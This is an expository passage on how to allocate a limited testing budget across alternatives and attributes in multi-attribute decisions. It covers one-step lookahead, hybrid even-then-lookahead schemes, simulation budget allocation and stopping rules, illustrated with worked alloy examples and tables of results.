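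For the untested alloy, elongation is the better test, although the $w_j s_j$ rule favours strength. The first elongation test is precise and removes most of the uncertainty about that attribute, so a second would add little. Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2019), in *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information*, proved a general result of this kind for someone who learns about several attributes continuously. In each stage, the best strategy divides effort in fixed proportions among the sources in use, and each new stage adds another source. For the alloy, the first stage would use only elongation and would end when the variance of the belief about it had halved, which takes less than one ordinary test. The engineer would then split effort two to one in favour of strength, following the $w_j s_j$ rule.

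With many alternatives, most of the tests should go to the leader and its closest competitors. *Optimal computing budget allocation*, a standard method for simulations, calculates how many runs each alternative should get. If two trailing alternatives are equally noisy but one is twice as far behind the leader, it gets about a quarter as many runs as the other.

Nobody knows the gaps or the error sizes before testing. In *Robust Sampling Budget Allocation Under Deep Uncertainty*, Perry, Xu and colleagues give an example in which 100 simulation runs are split 80, 15 and 5 among three designs. If the designs' true means are 90, 85 and 80 and the standard deviation of a run is 10, this split identifies the best design with a probability of about 95%. If the means are 88, 85 and 82 and the standard deviation is 15, the probability drops to 57%. Their method needs only ranges from experts, and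 picks the split whose worst shortfall from the ideal split is smallest. In this example, though, an even split would do better than 80, 15 and 5 in both cases, with probabilities of about 98% and 74%, because the uneven split leaves the leader's competitors poorly measured.

In *Optimal Simulation Budget Allocation Under Unknown Sampling Variance*, Du, Ryzhov and Gao (2025) estimated each unknown error variance along with the mean. They showed that having to learn the variances changes the best allocation. This effect could not appear in earlier methods, which treated known and unknown variances alike.

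### Looking one measurement ahead

The formula for the gain assumes normal distributions and a weighted sum. Herrmann and Mehta's procedure does the same calculation for any value function and any error distribution, using whole-number magnitudes. Ideally, it would plan all the remaining measurements together, but the number of possible situations grows far too quickly. With 12 alternatives, 3 attributes and 15 possible readings, there are about 540 possibilities for the first measurement and its result, and about 157 million for the first three. The procedure therefore acts as if the next measurement were the last:

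1. Take one attribute of one alternative. For each possible reading $w$, calculate its probability, $p(w) = \sum_y p_{ij}(y)\,p_j^e(w - y)$, where $p_{ij}(y)$ is the current probability that the magnitude is $y$ and $p_j^e$ gives the probability of each error.
2. Use Bayes' rule to find what the decision-maker would believe after that reading: $p_{ij}(x \mid w) = p_{ij}(x)\,p_j^e(w - x)/p(w)$.
3. Recalculate the alternative's expected utility and note the highest expected utility among all the alternatives.
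4. Average this highest figure over all the possible readings, weighted by their probabilities.
5. Do the same for every attribute of every alternative, and measure the one with the highest average.
6. Update the beliefs with the actual reading and start again. When the budget runs out, choose the alternative with the highest expected utility.

A second version replaces expected utility with the probability of being best throughout.

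A small example shows one step. The overall value is the average of strength and elongation, and the decision-maker is neutral towards risk. The first alloy is known to have a value of 5. The second alloy's strength is equally likely to be 4, 5 or 6, and its elongation is equally likely to be 4 or 5, so its expected value is 4.75. Every test has an error of −1, 0 or +1, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. These are the possible results of testing the second alloy's strength:

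| Reading | Probability | Expected strength afterwards | Expected value of the second alloy | Expected value of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/12 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 3/12 | 4.33 | 4.42 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 4/12 | 5.00 | 4.75 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 3/12 | 5.67 | 5.08 | 5.08 |
| 7 | 1/12 | 6.00 | 5.25 | 5.25 |

A reading of 6, for instance, could come from a strength of 6 with no error or a strength of 5 with an error of +1. The first is twice as likely, so the expected strength is 5.67. The last column averages 5.042, so the test is worth 0.042.

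Testing the second alloy's elongation has no value at first. Even if the engineer learned that the elongation was certainly 5, the alloy's expected value would rise only to 5, which ties with the first alloy. The procedure therefore tests strength. If the strength reading is 6, the second alloy becomes the better choice, and an elongation test now has a value of 0.021 because a reading of 3 would switch the choice back to the first alloy. One step earlier, the lookahead gave this test a value of zero because it didn't account for what the strength test might show.

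### Testing everything first

Herrmann and Mehta tested the procedure on the artificial decisions described earlier. One attribute in each decision tended to be low when the others were high, so the alternatives involved trade-offs. The value function was again either a weighted sum, with weights in proportion to 1, 2, 3 and so on, or the quadratic mean. The standard deviations of the errors ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 on the scale from 1 to 15.

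Both sizes of decision (12 alternatives with 3 attributes, and 9 with 4) have 36 combinations of alternative and attribute. Splitting the budget of 180 measurements evenly gives five to each combination, as in the earlier comparison of decision rules. Herrmann and Mehta compared this even split with pure lookahead and with *hybrid* procedures, which spread the first 36, 72, 108 or 144 measurements evenly and used lookahead for the rest. The table shows the average opportunity cost for a risk-neutral decision-maker who used the expected-utility version.

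| Measurements spread evenly first | 12 alternatives, weighted sum | 12 alternatives, quadratic mean | 9 alternatives, weighted sum | 9 alternatives, quadratic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure lookahead) | 0.0072 | 0.0092 | 0.0052 | 0.0114 |
| 36 | 0.0038 | 0.0044 | 0.0031 | 0.0043 |
| 72 | 0.0021 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0021 |
| 108 | 0.0021 | 0.0022 | 0.0031 | 0.0013 |
| 144 | 0.0029 | 0.0024 | 0.0028 | 0.0014 |
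| 180 (even split) | 0.0073 | 0.0072 | 0.0052 | 0.0036 |

The hybrids that spread at least 72 measurements evenly had lower average costs than both the even split and pure lookahead in every column. With 12 alternatives and a weighted sum, the hybrid that spread 108 measurements evenly led to a correct choice in 171 of 200 runs, compared with 142 for the even split and 147 for pure lookahead.

Pure lookahead often did well early on and then stopped improving. On average, it measured only 21 to 29 of the 36 combinations, and it tended to measure the same one repeatedly while choosing the same alternative each time. The elongation test in the small example suggests why. In the decisions with 12 alternatives and a weighted sum, an untested alternative has an expected value of 0.53. Even learning that its most heavily weighted attribute is at the maximum would raise this only to 0.77. Once the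 leader is safely above that level, perhaps no single reading could change the choice. If so, every measurement has an expected gain of exactly zero, and the procedure cannot rank them. If it breaks ties by taking the first combination on the list, it will measure that combination forever.

Spreading measurements evenly at first gives every good alternative a chance to get close to the lead. Lookahead can then concentrate on the strongest alternatives. When the first 36 measurements were spread evenly, the three best of the 12 alternatives ended up with 18%, 15% and 11% of all measurements, while the three worst got 6% or 7% each.

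The choice of value function affected pure lookahead more than the other methods. With 9 alternatives, its average loss was the same as the even split's under the weighted sum but three times as high under the quadratic mean. The version based on the probability of being best did even worse under the quadratic mean, with a loss of 0.0180 and 128 correct choices, against 151 for the even split. One possible reason is that the quadratic mean weights all four attributes equally, so a single reading can't raise an untested alternative as far as a reading of the top attribute can in the weighted sum. With 12 alternatives, however, the probability version beat the even split under both value functions, making 155 correct choices against 130 with the weighted sum and 163 against 146 with the quadratic mean.

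With 9 alternatives, the hybrids had significantly lower opportunity costs than the even split in 12 of 16 comparisons for risk-neutral decision-makers but in only 3 of 16 for risk-averse ones. However, the hybrids made almost the same number of correct choices for risk-averse decision-makers as for risk-neutral ones. A risk-averse decision-maker loses very little utility by choosing the second-best alternative, so the procedures differ little in opportunity cost.

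Herrmann and Mehta recommend spreading a majority of the measurements evenly. Their results support this only loosely, since spreading 72 of the 180 measurements evenly worked about as well as spreading 108 or 144 in most cases. Computing time is a better reason to spread more of them evenly. With 9 alternatives, pure lookahead took about 12 to 14 minutes per run in the expected-utility version, but only 10 seconds when the first 108 measurements were spread evenly. That saving matters little if each measurement takes a day of laboratory work.

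A small budget may be too small for an even first round. *Design and Comparison Of Sample Allocation Schemes For Multi-Attribute Decision Making*, a University of Maryland thesis supervised by Herrmann, compared one-at-a-time allocation with proportional and even splits. One-at-a-time allocation was significantly better when the budget was small, and its advantage shrank as the budget grew. This fits the experiment, where pure lookahead progressed quickly before it stalled.

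### Too many alternatives to test

The detector office could not easily have followed the advice to measure everything first, because one round would have taken thousands of tests. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* shows that measuring everything can also be a mistake, because when many alternatives look identical, it is often better to ignore some and test the others thoroughly.

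Suppose an engineer has 100 untested alloys and can run 100 tests of overall value, and the standard deviation of the test error is four times that of the alloys' true values. Testing each alloy once and picking the highest reading gives an alloy that is on average 0.61 standard deviations better than a random one. Testing only ten random alloys, ten times each, and picking the highest average gives one that is 0.95 standard deviations better.

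The paradox arises because the first few measurements of an alternative can be worth less than the later ones. For the untested alloy in the earlier table, the strength test is worth 0.0008 and the elongation test 0.0017, but the two together are worth 0.0053, about twice the sum. Either result alone would rarely be good enough to put the alloy ahead of Q, but two good results often would. An analyst can therefore improve on one-step lookahead by calculating the value of several measurements together, such as a full set of tests on one alternative.

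Another approach is to design the procedure so that it cannot get stuck. Du and colleagues prove that their procedures eventually reach the best allocation without forced exploration such as Herrmann and Mehta's even first round. The guarantee applies only as the number of measurements grows without limit, and their procedures choose between whole designs, not between attributes. It is unclear how much of the advantage would remain with a budget of 180 measurements on 36 combinations.

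### Unsettled preferences and minimum requirements

All these procedures use a value function that the decision-maker has already settled. *Guessing preferences* (2011) considers an analyst who must spend the simulation budget before learning exactly what the decision-maker wants. The analyst puts a probability distribution on the utility function as well as on the attributes. Shah, Astudillo and Frazier, in *Multi-Attribute Optimization Under Preference Uncertainty*, treat a similar problem, in which the analyst must choose which designs to evaluate when the decision-maker's earlier answers have only partly determined the utility function.

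In the alloy example, suppose the weight of strength will turn out to be 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability, and the engineer will learn which after testing but before ordering. If it is 0.4, Q leads by 0.063 and further tests hardly matter. If it is 0.6, P leads by 0.023 and another strength test is worth 0.0045. On average, the strength test is worth about 0.0022, while an elongation test is worth only 0.0001.

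Finding out the weight is worth 0.011 if the engineer would otherwise order without knowing it, because half the time it would change the order from Q to P. That is three times the value of another strength test, so an engineer with doubts of this size should spend an afternoon on the swing-weighting questions before booking the laboratory.

Minimum requirements also change what to measure. *Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits* (2024) studies alternatives whose value is the average of their attributes, with the requirement that every attribute reach a threshold. As in the detector problem, each measurement covers one attribute of one alternative. One weak attribute can make even the alternative with the highest average unacceptable, so the decision-maker also has to check attributes that contribute little to the average.

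Mukherjee and Moharir (2026), in *Fixed-Budget Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits*, solve the version with a fixed number of measurements, using an algorithm called Feasibility Constrained Successive Rejects. They derive a lower bound on the error probability of any algorithm and show that their algorithm's error probability falls at nearly the best possible rate as the budget grows. It also did better than the obvious alternatives in their experiments. Unlike Herrmann and Mehta's procedure, it comes with a guarantee, but only for a plain average with thresholds.

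### When to stop testing

Herrmann and Mehta assume that someone has already decided how many measurements to pay for. Liu and Chamberlain (2019), in *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?*, offer a way to make that decision before taking any readings. Their formula assumes normal distributions and selection by the highest estimates. If better measurement reduces the error variance from $s_1^2$ to $s_2^2$ and the true values have variance $\tau^2$, the advantage of the selected alternatives over the average grows by a factor of

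$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + s_1^2}{\tau^2 + s_2^2}}.$$

For an engineer who picks the best of several alloys like P and Q, running every strength test twice increases this advantage by 4.7%. Running both the strength and elongation tests twice increases it by 5.9%, so repeating the elongation tests adds little. Liu and Chamberlain warn that an organization making only a few selections may not see a clear benefit from better measurement, because luck in the individual choices can hide it. They suggest that larger organizations can justify the investment more easily.

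Stopping as soon as the next test costs more than its expected gain can end testing too early, because two tests may be worth doing together even when neither is worth doing alone. Suppose each test costs the equivalent of 0.0025 in overall value. Neither test of the untested alloy is worth that much alone, so the engineer would never test it under this rule. Yet both tests together are worth 0.0053 and cost 0.0050.

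*Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulations with five alternatives. The simulations compared two procedures. One decided after each round whether to continue, and the other planned all the remaining measurements after a first stage. The step-by-step procedure had a lower total cost of measurements and mistakes when the early results reliably identified the inferior alternatives. When the best alternative was also the noisiest, it stopped too early, and its savings on measurements did not make up for its worse choices. The paper attributes this to the procedure's short horizon. According to the paper, a rule that looks several steps ahead should do better, but building one is left to future research.
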